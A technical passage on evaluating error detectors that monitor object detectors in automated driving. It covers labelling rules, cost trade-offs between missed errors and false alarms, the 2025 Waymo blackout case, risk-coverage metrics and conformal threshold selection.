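Yatbaz and colleagues discuss a KITTI frame on which Faster R-CNN missed a cyclist but which their rule labelled error-free. They acknowledge that this mistake could lead to a crash. They also write that their error detector couldn't classify the scene correctly, which suggests that it raised an alarm and the evaluation counted it as false.

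### Any missed object

Two of the other studies don't use averaging and count a frame as an error if the detector misses even one object. A predicted box must fit the object with an IoU of at least 0.5 in Keser and Knoll, and above 0.7 in the lidar study by Yatbaz and colleagues. The missed cyclist makes the frame an error under either rule.

A minimum IoU of 0.7 is considerably stricter than one of 0.5. If a predicted box has the right size but is shifted along one side by a fraction *s* of that side's length, the IoU is (1 − *s*) / (1 + *s*). For a car 4.5 metres long, a lengthwise shift of one metre gives an IoU of 0.64, which passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7. For a pedestrian whose box is 60 centimetres wide, a sideways shift of 11 centimetres brings the IoU below 0.7, so the frame counts as an error even though the object detector found the pedestrian.

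Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, gives the example of a perception system that detects only the rear end of a truck. The detected box may be too short to match the truck, although the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind. A looser matching requirement would accept this box, but might also match a wrong box to an unrelated object nearby.

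Rules based on missed objects have two further weaknesses. They ignore invented objects, so a frame in which the object detector reports a pedestrian on an empty road counts as error-free if the detector also finds every real object. They also make crowded frames more likely to count as error frames. If an object detector has an independent 2% chance of missing each object, a frame with five objects has a 10% chance of being an error frame, and one with 40 objects has a 55% chance. An error detector could therefore achieve a fairly good AUROC by recognising busy streets, without any evidence of what the object detector missed.

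### Moving the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.7

In the camera study, Yatbaz and colleagues monitored YOLOv8 with their pruned-activation method and varied, in steps of 0.1, the mAP cut-off below which a frame counts as an error. A higher cut-off means more frames count as errors.

| mAP cut-off | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: FNR | BDD100K: AUROC | BDD100K: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9499 | 6.5% | 0.8645 | 38.9% |
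| 0.5 | 0.9200 | 8.3% | 0.8176 | 32.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.8412 | 36.5% | 0.7975 | 38.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.6384 | 44.3% | 0.7502 | 28.4% |

On KITTI, both metrics get worse as the cut-off rises. On BDD100K, AUROC also falls, but the FNR is lowest at the highest cut-off. From the FNRs alone, a reader would conclude that raising the cut-off makes errors harder to catch on KITTI and easier to catch on BDD100K.

Yatbaz and colleagues attribute the changes to the balance between the classes and to the kind of error each cut-off includes. A higher cut-off adds subtle errors, such as missed distant objects, which may not affect safety. A very low cut-off leaves few error frames to learn from, and some frames with critical errors count as error-free. They consider 0.5 the best compromise across all metrics.

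Subtle errors are a convincing explanation for the falling AUROC. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 relabels as errors only the frames with an mAP between those values, and these probably look much like the frames just above 0.7. A change in class balance could lower AUROC only by affecting how well the error detector learns. Yatbaz and colleagues don't report the number of error frames at each cut-off, so readers can't separate the two effects. They also retuned the error detector's training at every cut-off, so each row of the table describes a different model.

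On BDD100K, the FNR is lower at a cut-off of 0.7 than at 0.4, probably in part because the error detector raises more false alarms at 0.7. If the ROC curves are concave, the limits used for the main comparisons put the FPR at no more than 17% at 0.4 and at least 22% at 0.7. On KITTI, the same assumption gives an FPR of at least 28% at a cut-off of 0.7, where the detector also misses 44% of errors.

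A cut-off of 0.4 gives the highest AUROC on both datasets by counting more of the object detector's mistakes as acceptable, so the experiment can't show which cut-off is best for a vehicle.

### Errors close to the vehicle

None of these rules depends on where an object is. A frame counts as an error frame whether the missed object is a parked car 60 metres away or a pedestrian in the vehicle's path. If the error detector raises no alarm, either frame adds one to the count of missed errors.

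In *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues restrict the rule to an ellipse around the car, extending 30 metres ahead, 20 metres behind and 10 metres to either side. A frame is an error frame if the object detector misses an object that lies at least partly inside the ellipse, again at an IoU of 0.7. This restriction lowered the share of error frames from 63% to 33% with PointPillars on KITTI, and from 98% to 75% with CenterPoint on nuScenes. The corridor rule in the later TRIM study gave 15% with the same object detector and dataset.

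The 98% figure also affects the whole-scene results for nuScenes. If the share was similar in the test frames, every FPR in that half of the lidar comparison was calculated from about 2% of the frames.

The researchers tested two versions of the filter. One applies the ellipse only to the labels, so the error detector still receives activations from the full point cloud. The other also removes all lidar points outside the ellipse. The table compares both versions with the last-layer error detector from the whole-scene lidar study, which used the same object detectors and datasets.

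| Labels and input | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: FNR | KITTI: FPR | nuScenes: AUROC | nuScenes: FNR | nuScenes: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene, full point cloud | 0.804 | 19.0% | 37.3% | 0.892 | 14.2% | 28.8% |
| Ellipse, full point cloud | 0.835 | 29.3% | 19.2% | 0.770 | 37.9% | 21.2% |
| Ellipse, cropped point cloud | 0.738 | 29.1% | 36.3% | 0.809 | 13.5% | 46.7% |

The first two rows differ mainly in the labels used for training and testing. The new labels raised AUROC by 0.03 on KITTI and lowered it by 0.12 on nuScenes. The FNR rose on both datasets. Yatbaz and colleagues decline to compare filtered and unfiltered methods because the tasks differ, and they are right that the rows don't show which method is better. But the rows do show that an AUROC means little without the rule used to label the frames.

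The last two rows use the same rule, so they can be compared. On KITTI, both versions miss 29% of errors, but cropping the point cloud nearly doubles the false alarms. On nuScenes, cropping raises the AUROC and greatly lowers the FNR, but it more than doubles the FPR.

Yatbaz and colleagues expect the filter to reduce unnecessary alerts. The published rates support this if the shares of error frames also hold for the test sets. On KITTI, alarms per 1,000 frames fall from about 650 for the whole scene to 480 with the cropped point cloud. On nuScenes, they fall only from about 850 to 770, which is probably still too many for drivers to accept.

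The ellipse is open to criticism because the researchers chose its size for the best error detection, and only partly for what a car needs to see. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues calculate that an automatically braking car needs 22 metres at 30 km/h, including safety margins and processing time. Their formula gives 45 metres at 50 km/h. A pedestrian 40 metres ahead therefore matters at that speed, but she is outside the ellipse.

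### Weighting errors by severity

A boundary treats an object just inside it as fully relevant and one just outside as irrelevant. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead give every object a criticality between 0 and 1. It combines three values, for the object's current distance, the closest distance at which it will pass if neither party changes speed or direction, and the time until then. Each value is

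max(0, 1 − *x*² / *Z*²),

where *x* is the distance or time and *Z* is the limit at which it stops mattering. The criticality is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t),

so an object is fully critical if any one of the three values is 1. The safety-weighted recall of an object detector is then, roughly, the criticality of the objects it finds divided by the criticality of all objects.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared how well nine object detectors found cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The detectors ranked differently than they did under ordinary AP in 567 combinations when a predicted box had to be within 0.5 metres of the true centre, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 metres away.

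Error detectors could be scored in a similar way. Each error frame would receive the criticality of the most critical object that the object detector missed, and the severity-weighted FNR would be

(total weight of missed error frames) / (total weight of all error frames).

Suppose 10 of 100 error frames are critical and have a weight of 1, while the other 90 have a weight of 0.1. One detector misses 1 critical frame and 29 others, and a second misses 8 critical frames and 22 others. Both have an unweighted FNR of 30%, but their weighted FNRs are 21% and 54%.

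A simpler option is to report a separate FNR for each level of severity. In the example, the first error detector misses 10% of the critical errors and 32% of the others, while the second misses 80% and 24%. Feifel and colleagues do this for object detectors, separating clearly visible pedestrians within the 22-metre braking distance from those further away. Of their four network designs, the one that ranked last on the standard test came second for nearby pedestrians, although the confidence intervals there overlapped. With separate rates, readers can see where the misses are and apply their own weights, but the most severe group may contain very few frames.

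The main objection to both approaches is that someone has to decide what is severe, and reasonable people will disagree. For example, with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a parked car 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side of a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second has a criticality of 0.99. That is almost the same as the criticality of a pedestrian directly in the vehicle's path. With limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, the car's criticality is 0.36. Ceccarelli and Montecchi use both sets of limits and say that the right choice depends on the application.

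Simple distance bands also involve judgements that are easy to miss. Feifel and colleagues identify nearby pedestrians by the height of their boxes in the image, assuming a person 1.7 metres tall, so a child of 1.2 metres would count as nearby only within about 15.5 metres. Their nearby group also excludes heavily occluded pedestrians, such as someone stepping out from behind a van.

Hoss calls excluding areas from testing delicate, because a pedestrian far from the road may be running towards it. He also thinks it is probably impossible to specify in advance everything safe driving requires. He cites work by Schreier and colleagues in which conventional measures predicted driving performance better than measures designed around the vehicle's planning.

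These are good reasons to publish the weights and to report the unweighted FNR alongside the weighted one, but weaker reasons to use the unweighted FNR alone. Equal weights are also a judgement, and few people would defend giving a parked car the same weight as a pedestrian.

### Gaps in the annotations

Every rule compares the object detector's output with human annotations, which are sometimes incomplete. If the annotators and the object detector both overlook a pedestrian, the frame counts as error-free. An error detector that flags the frame is right, but the evaluation records a false alarm.

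Keser and Knoll show two apparent false alarms on KITTI, one with distant vehicles and one with a bicycle, and attribute them to missing annotations. The object detector had found the unlabelled objects in both frames, so the examples don't support their suggestion that the error detector may be revealing gaps in perception. With complete annotations, the frames would still have been error-free under Keser and Knoll's rule, and the alarms would still have been false. Under the mAP rule, correct boxes on unlabelled objects would count as wrong and could turn a good frame into an error frame.

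Gaps in the labels can also make the measured FNR too low. The invented error detector from the first section caught 70 of 100 errors and raised 90 false alarms on 900 error-free frames. Suppose 20 of those 900 frames contain an unlabelled object that the object detector missed. If the error detector raised an alarm on 16 of them, its true FNR is 28% instead of 30%. If it raised an alarm on only 5, its true FNR is 37.5%. The second case seems more likely, since objects that annotators overlook are often small, distant or poorly lit, and the error detector may miss them too.

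Evaluators can estimate the effect by having people re-examine a random sample of the supposedly error-free frames. The sample has to include frames without an alarm. Checking only the false alarms would reclassify some of them as caught errors but would never uncover a missed error, so the FNR could only fall.

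## How to weigh missed errors against false alarms

Once evaluators have decided which frames count as errors, they can compare thresholds and detectors by their false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR). To choose a threshold or detector, they must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed error.

### Expected cost per frame

Let C_M be the cost of a missed error and C_F the cost of a false alarm. With a base rate π, an FNR of *m* and an FPR of *f*, the average cost per frame is

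cost = π · *m* · C_M + (1 − π) · *f* · C_F.

The first term is the share of frames with a missed error, multiplied by C_M, the harm done by one miss. The second is the share of frames with a false alarm, multiplied by C_F, the harm done by one false alarm. The unit of harm doesn't matter, so it is simplest to set C_F to 1. C_M is then the number of false alarms that together do as much harm as one miss.

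C_M should include only harm that an alarm would have prevented. If a warning would come too late for the driver to react, a better threshold would not prevent the crash.

The hypothetical detector from the first section has a base rate of 10% and three operating points. The table gives its cost per frame for two values of C_M.

| Threshold | FNR | FPR | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
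|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 2% | 0.32 | 1.22 |

The middle threshold gives the smallest weighted total of misses and false alarms if a miss has a weight of 5, and the lowest threshold does if the weight is 20. The two thresholds give equal totals at a weight of 9.

### The slope at the best threshold

A developer who can choose any threshold can find the best one from the slope of the ROC curve. Suppose she lowers the threshold slightly, so that the share of errors caught rises by Δ*t* and the FPR by Δ*f*. The cost falls by π · C_M · Δ*t* and rises by (1 − π) · C_F · Δ*f*. The change pays as long as

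Δ*t* / Δ*f* > (1 − π) · C_F / (π · C_M).

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. She should therefore lower the threshold only as long as this slope is greater than the right side. This assumes that the slope never increases as the threshold drops.

Detectors A and B, which both had an AUROC of 0.85, illustrate this rule. Detector A recognised 70% of errors perfectly and couldn't tell the rest from error-free frames, while detector B gave only weak evidence of each error. With a base rate of 6.5% and C_F = 1, the critical slope is 14.4 / C_M.

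| Cost of a miss | Detector | FPR at the best threshold | FNR | Cost per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 0% | 30% | 0.195 |
| 10 | B | 16% | 31% | 0.36 |
| 100 | A | 100% | 0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | B | 72% | 2% | 0.80 |

If a miss has a weight of 10, the critical slope is 1.44. Detector A's ROC curve rises vertically to a 70% detection rate and then continues at a slope of only 0.30, so its best threshold is at the corner. Detector B has about the same FNR at its best threshold but also raises false alarms on 16% of error-free frames, which makes its weighted total of misses and false alarms nearly twice as high.

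If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the critical slope falls to 0.144, which is below 0.30. The developer should then lower detector A's threshold until it raises an alarm on every frame. Outside the easy errors, a frame has a 2% chance of being an error frame, and an alarm is worth raising at any chance above about 1%. Detector B now has the lower overall loss.

The better detector changes when a miss is given about 31 times the weight of a false alarm, so the two AUROCs of 0.85 can't determine which one to choose. The base rate matters as much as this weight. If only 1% of frames were error frames, a miss would need 330 times the weight of a false alarm, instead of 48 times, before it was worth moving detector A's operating point away from the corner of its ROC curve.

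Both detectors may be unusable at the higher cost for a missed error. Detector B would raise about seven false alarms a second on a camera that records ten error-free frames a second. If the developer limits the FPR to 5%, detector A is again the better of the two, with a cost per frame of 1.90 against 3.76 for detector B. But both then cost more than raising an alarm on every frame, which has a cost of 0.94.

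No manufacturer would fit an alarm that is always on, so something in this calculation must be wrong. The error is probably the assumption that every false alarm does the same harm, which is reasonable when false alarms are occasional but not when they occur on most frames.

### What false alarms cost in driving

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), points out that the two usual responses can be dangerous. Handing control to the driver is hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A needless stop in the fast lane can cause a crash that would not have happened without the alarm, so such a false alarm should be counted as a safety risk as well as an inconvenience.

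Drivers who have received many false takeover requests may stop responding. If drivers respond to a share *r* of justified alarms, the share of errors that nobody acts on is 1 − *r*(1 − *m*). Suppose they respond to 90% of alarms when the invented detector runs at a threshold of 0.5, and to 60% when it runs at 0.3, where three alarms in four are false. Nobody then acts on 37% of errors at 0.5 and 46% at 0.3, even though the FNR is better at 0.3. These response rates are invented, but they show that C_M and C_F depend on the threshold.

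Driverless vehicles have to stop or ask for help. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote employee to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, late answers and more congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

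City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of stalled cars at over 1,500. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, and one result was a 40-minute delay for an ambulance. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

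Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator its stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". This is consistent with SFCTA's count of three, but even a small number is concerning when one instance involves an ambulance.

A confirmation request is much like an error detector's alarm, though not quite the same, because the car waits when its own assessment is uncertain. If the car was about to treat the junction correctly, the request was in effect a false alarm. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the share that were needless, so nobody can calculate an FPR from it.

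Each false alarm can do more harm as the number of false alarms rises. Suppose a remote team can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 120, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, and after half an hour 600 cars are standing in the road. Each request takes no more work to answer than before, but the cars wait much longer. The stopped cars can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, describes images of robotaxis that blocked other robotaxis, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

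Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". If he is right, the consequences of a false alarm depended more on how many people were available to answer than on the cars. Waymo's product director told the city's supervisors that the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals had together created the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

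Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It is also giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Making the cars ask less often would, like raising a threshold, reduce justified requests along with needless ones. Outage information is new evidence, so it could reduce needless requests without reducing justified ones.

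### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose to measure what happens to the vehicle instead of counting alarms. For each input they estimate a safety return, which is high if the vehicle stays out of danger afterwards, and a mission return, which is high if it makes progress. They then compare the vehicle with and without the error detector, and with a perfect perception system:

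- safety gain = average of (safety return with the error detector − safety return without it)
- residual hazard = average of (safety return with perfect perception − safety return with the error detector)
- availability cost = average of (mission return without the error detector − mission return with it)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system, which no error detector can change.

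In the simplest version, the safety return is 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures then become shares of all frames:

- safety gain = caught errors / all frames = π(1 − *m*)
- residual hazard = missed errors / all frames = π*m*
- availability cost = false alarms / all frames = (1 − π)*f*

They are 0.07, 0.03 and 0.09 for the invented detector at a threshold of 0.5. The expected cost per frame is C_M times the residual hazard plus C_F times the availability cost, so calculating it requires only these two measures and the values of C_M and C_F.

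The simple version treats all errors alike, which Guerin and colleagues consider its main weakness. In the full version, evaluators can run a simulation to see which errors lead to accidents. The researchers simulated a car that used YOLOv5, an object detector, to look for pedestrians. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and sensor faults, and in every run a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The error detector raised an alarm when the image lost contrast or when boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next, and any alarm stopped the car.

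| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| By accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the first row, the error detector prevented only half of the accidents and the car lost 80% of its availability, although the FNR of 24% and FPR of 9% look good. The car lost so much availability mainly because a single false alarm ended the run. If false alarms were independent, a car with an FPR of 9% would have one about every 12 frames, and a run lasted 220 frames.

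Both figures in the second row depend on strong simplifications. A real car would usually drive on after a needless stop, so the figure for lost availability is probably too high. The simulated car also stopped instantly, with nobody behind it, so the figure for the safety gain is too high as well. Still, the test shows that an evaluator can't predict the effect on accidents from the two error rates alone.

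The safety gain can even be negative for some inputs. Guerin and colleagues also tested an error detector for drones making emergency landings. When they judged it by whether it rejected unsafe landing zones, its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard was 0.195. When they judged it by where the drone finally landed, the gain was 0.108 and the hazard was 0.212. If the detector rejects a good landing zone, the drone may have no other safe place to go. A car that has to stop wherever it is has a similar problem.

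### Two studies that use the framework

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies the simple version to aircraft. A small version of YOLOv5 is used to detect the runway in images of a landing approach. It failed on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, so the hazard without any monitor was 0.202. The researchers added three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits the system was designed for. The second checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. The third, which is the most similar to the error detectors in the driving studies, compares the network's internal values with those it had during correct detections.

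| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight limits only | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 77% | 20% |
| Image properties only | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80% | 19% |
| Internal values only | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 80% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 52% | 39% |

The last two columns are derived from the others and are not in the paper. Together, the monitors reject about half of the images on which the model fails and reduce availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, but write that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

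The second conclusion is the more important one. Random alarms would produce 0.798 / 0.202, or about four, false alarms for every error caught. The monitor of internal values produces 1.7. Adding the check on flight limits catches more errors but brings four further false alarms for each, and adding the check on image properties then brings almost five. On these images, the two additions were no better than chance at finding errors. (The check on flight limits has another purpose, which is to keep the system within its approved conditions.)

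On deliberately corrupted images, the check on image properties caught nearly all errors in some tests, but often by rejecting almost every image. With mild sensor noise, for example, its residual hazard was 0 but its availability cost was 0.679. The model would have been right on 68.1% of those images, so the check rejected almost all of its correct predictions. Dario and colleagues accept this because such corruption is rare in practice. Their argument is fair for an isolated sensor fault but weaker for fog, which can affect every vehicle in a region at once.

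Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) also applied the framework to driving in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. They monitored YOLOv5 on BDD100K with readable rules about weather, time of day, road type and image quality. They first counted any missed object as an error, then only a missed stopped car in a region ahead of the vehicle. They compared their rules with standard classifiers and with random alarms.

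For the hazardous misses, their rules had a safety gain of 0.0, which means they caught none of them. Their availability cost was 0.032, far below the 0.39 to 0.77 of the other monitors. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the rules safeguard the car against these errors without reducing its availability, but the safety gain in their own table contradicts the first part of that claim. A monitor that adds false alarms and prevents nothing is worse than no monitor, however much more weight a miss gets than a false alarm. The neural network in the same comparison caught about 85% of the hazardous misses but raised false alarms on 77% of all frames.

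The researchers attribute the low gain to how few hazards remained after they excluded the conditions in which the object detector was unreliable. This explanation has some merit, since the published rates imply that only about a dozen frames contained a hazardous miss, which is too few to rank the monitors. The results are also inconsistent. The safety gain and the residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same frames, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47 when any missed object counts as an error. Readers can make this check on any paper that uses the framework.

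### Risk-coverage curves

Risk-coverage curves offer another way to combine the two kinds of mistake. For an error detector, coverage is the share of frames that pass without an alarm, and the risk at that coverage has two definitions:

- selective risk = missed errors / frames without an alarm
- generalised risk = missed errors / all frames

The invented detector raises no alarm on 840 of 1,000 frames, and 30 of those 840 are errors. Its coverage is therefore 84%, its selective risk 3.6% (30 of 840), and its generalised risk 3.0% (30 of 1,000). Generalised risk is the same quantity as the simple form of the residual hazard.

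AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and AUGRC is the same for generalised risk. Lower is better for both. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, introduced AUGRC and showed that it depends only on AUROC and the accuracy of the monitored model. In terms of the base rate π, which is 1 minus that accuracy,

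AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · π(1 − π) + π² / 2.

Both areas account for the object detector's accuracy because a developer can prevent undetected errors by improving either the object detector or the error detector. AUROC does not account for it, which is why 100 obvious new errors could raise AUROC from 0.80 to about 0.90 in an earlier example. If that test has 1,000 frames and began with 100 errors, the same change raises AUGRC from 0.023 to 0.037, which correctly indicates worse performance.

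Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC for this reason. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, criticised it because it gives too much weight to the errors that the error detector rates as safest. Such an error counts at almost every coverage, and at low coverage it is divided by few frames. The nine frames used earlier show the effect.

| Scores | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC |
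|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.148 | 0.247 |
| Error frame at 0.3 drops to 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Error frame at 0.8 drops to 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.173 | 0.285 |

Each change puts two more pairs in the wrong order, so both have the same effect on AUROC and the same effect on AUGRC. But AURC rises by two thirds in the first case and by less than a sixth in the second.

When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the three best of 13 methods changed on five of six datasets. In one comparison on small photographs, AURC gave a better score to a method with both a less accurate classifier and a worse ranking. A few confident errors caused this result, and many of them were on images that were ambiguous or had the wrong label. This sensitivity is worrying for driving data, where annotations have gaps.

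Some researchers have abandoned AURC, but *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) keeps a version of it to emphasise low coverage. Its rankings by the two measures also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.91.

An error detector in a car should be judged at high coverage rather than low, because a car that drives normally has to let most frames pass without an alarm. At a base rate of 6.5%, AURC is about 0.021 for detector A and 0.015 for detector B, so B is clearly better by that measure. But at an FPR of 5% or less, B misses at least about twice as many errors as A. A has the higher AURC because its undetectable errors are spread over all its scores, including the lowest.

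AUGRC avoids this mistake but can't separate the two detectors. It is 0.011 for both, because they have the same AUROC and monitor the same object detector. On a fixed object detector, AUGRC always ranks error detectors exactly as AUROC does, and like AUROC it doesn't depend on the operating point. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range of coverage, much like a partial AUROC, if some of the range is known not to matter. They also accept single operating points for evaluating a specific application.

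The usual versions of both measures also count all errors alike. *UtilityBench* (2026), a paper on language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC even though one places its severe errors at more harmful positions in the ranking. In driving, an error detector could swap the scores of a missed pedestrian and a missed parked car without changing its AURC. The risk function can include severity, but Guerin and colleagues object that risk-coverage measures still omit the harm caused by needless alarms. Coverage counts the frames with alarms but doesn't distinguish a takeover request in a car park from an emergency stop on a motorway.

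### When nobody can price a crash

All these calculations need a value for C_M, and there are serious objections to assigning one. Many people think it wrong to express a death as a number of needless braking manoeuvres. Even those who accept the idea rarely know what value to use, because it depends on both the harm of a crash and the chance that a missed error leads to one.

Suppose a crash is a million times as bad as a false alarm. If one missed error frame in 10,000 leads to a crash, a miss is on average 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and detector B is preferable. If one in 100,000 does, a miss is only 10 times as bad, and detector A is preferable. Both rates are guesses, and there is seldom enough data to tell which is closer to the truth.

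Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody states one, and the slope rule can be used to calculate it. If a developer sets detector B's threshold to give an FPR of 5%, the slope of its ROC curve there is 3.8. At a base rate of 6.5%, that threshold would be the best one only if a miss were about 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would defend that ratio. Choosing a threshold by setting a limit on the FNR or the FPR also implies a ratio.

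A more practical approach is to report the penalty over a range of ratios and let readers find their own. The landing study provides enough data for this. The table shows the penalty per image when each false alarm counts as 1.

| Cost of a miss | No monitor | Internal values only | All three monitors | Reject every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
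| 10 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1.36 | 0.80 |

If a missed error is only as bad as a false alarm (a ratio of 1), having no monitor is best. At a ratio of 3, the monitor of internal values is worth using. From about 5 upwards, rejecting every image is better than using any of the monitors, so this model isn't fit to be used on such images, however the engineers combine the monitors. To reach that conclusion, people only need to agree that landing by a wrong estimate of the runway's position is more than five times as bad as ignoring a correct one. They don't have to put a price on a crash.

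A range doesn't always settle the choice. For example, any range that includes 31 leaves the choice between detectors A and B open, but what is known about false alarms can help. Detector B is better only where its best threshold gives an FPR above 40%, which no driver would tolerate. Detector A catches more errors at every FPR below about 23%. Although it would still miss more than a fifth of the errors, it is the better choice for any car that could use one of the two, however serious a miss is.

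## How to set a threshold and show that few errors are missed

A developer who can't say how many false alarms are as bad as one missed error can instead cap the false negative rate (FNR) at a chosen level ε, say 5%. She then uses the highest threshold that keeps the FNR at or below ε, because this gives the lowest possible false positive rate (FPR) under that cap. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach.

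The cap on the FNR is meant to hold on the road, but the developer can only measure the FNR on the frames she has. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested the obvious method, which is to pick the best threshold that meets the cap in the available data. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each and capped the more serious error rate at 5%. Only about half of the chosen thresholds kept the true rate below 5%, because the method picks a threshold that only just meets the cap in one sample. Cross-validation did no better.

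### A threshold from held-out error frames

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use held-out data to give statistical guarantees, whatever the model and however its scores are distributed. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use it to cap the FNR of warning systems. For an error detector, the procedure is:

1. Hold out *n* error frames that played no part in training.
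2. Compute the error detector's score for each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k*, the whole part of ε(*n* + 1).
4. Raise an alarm at or above the *k*-th lowest score. If *k* is 0, raise an alarm on every frame.

With 98 error frames and a cap of 5%, ε(*n* + 1) is 4.95, so *k* is 4 and the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. With a cap of 1%, ε(*n* + 1) is 0.99, so *k* is 0 and the detector can meet the cap only by raising an alarm on every frame. With one more error frame, *k* would be 1 and the threshold would be the lowest score.

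If a new error frame is of the same kind as the 98 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 99 possible places in the ranking. Four of those places are below the fourth-lowest held-out score, so the chance of a miss is 4/99, or 4.0%.

(The version that Luo and colleagues print uses a safety score, where low means danger, and guarantees ε + 1/(*n* + 1). They tell users to subtract the extra term from ε beforehand, which leads to the same thresholds in this example. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, states the shorter rule.)

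None of the four steps uses error-free frames, so the guarantee still holds if the base rate changes. A developer can therefore deliberately collect difficult drives to find more errors, provided the errors themselves stay typical. But leaving out error-free frames also means the procedure doesn't control the FPR, which the developer has to measure afterwards.

### An average guarantee and a high-confidence one

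The 4.0% is an average over all the sets of 98 error frames that the developer might have collected, but she has only one. If the low scores in her set happen to be higher than usual, her threshold will be too high, and the true FNR will exceed the cap for as long as she uses that threshold.

Tong and colleagues offer a stricter rule that limits the chance of this. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* error scores, the probability that the true FNR exceeds ε is at most

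Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1) C(*n*, *j*) ε^*j* (1 − ε)^(*n* − *j*),

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* frames from *n*. This is the probability of seeing fewer than *k* misses in *n* error frames when the true FNR is exactly ε. The developer picks the largest *k* for which the sum stays below a tolerance such as 5%. The table compares three ways to choose the threshold from 98 error frames with a cap of 5%.

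| Rule | Threshold | Average FNR | Chance that the true FNR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed FNR at most 5% | 5th-lowest score | 5.1% | 45% |
| Conformal | 4th-lowest score | 4.0% | 27% |
| High confidence | 2nd-lowest score | 2.0% | 4% |

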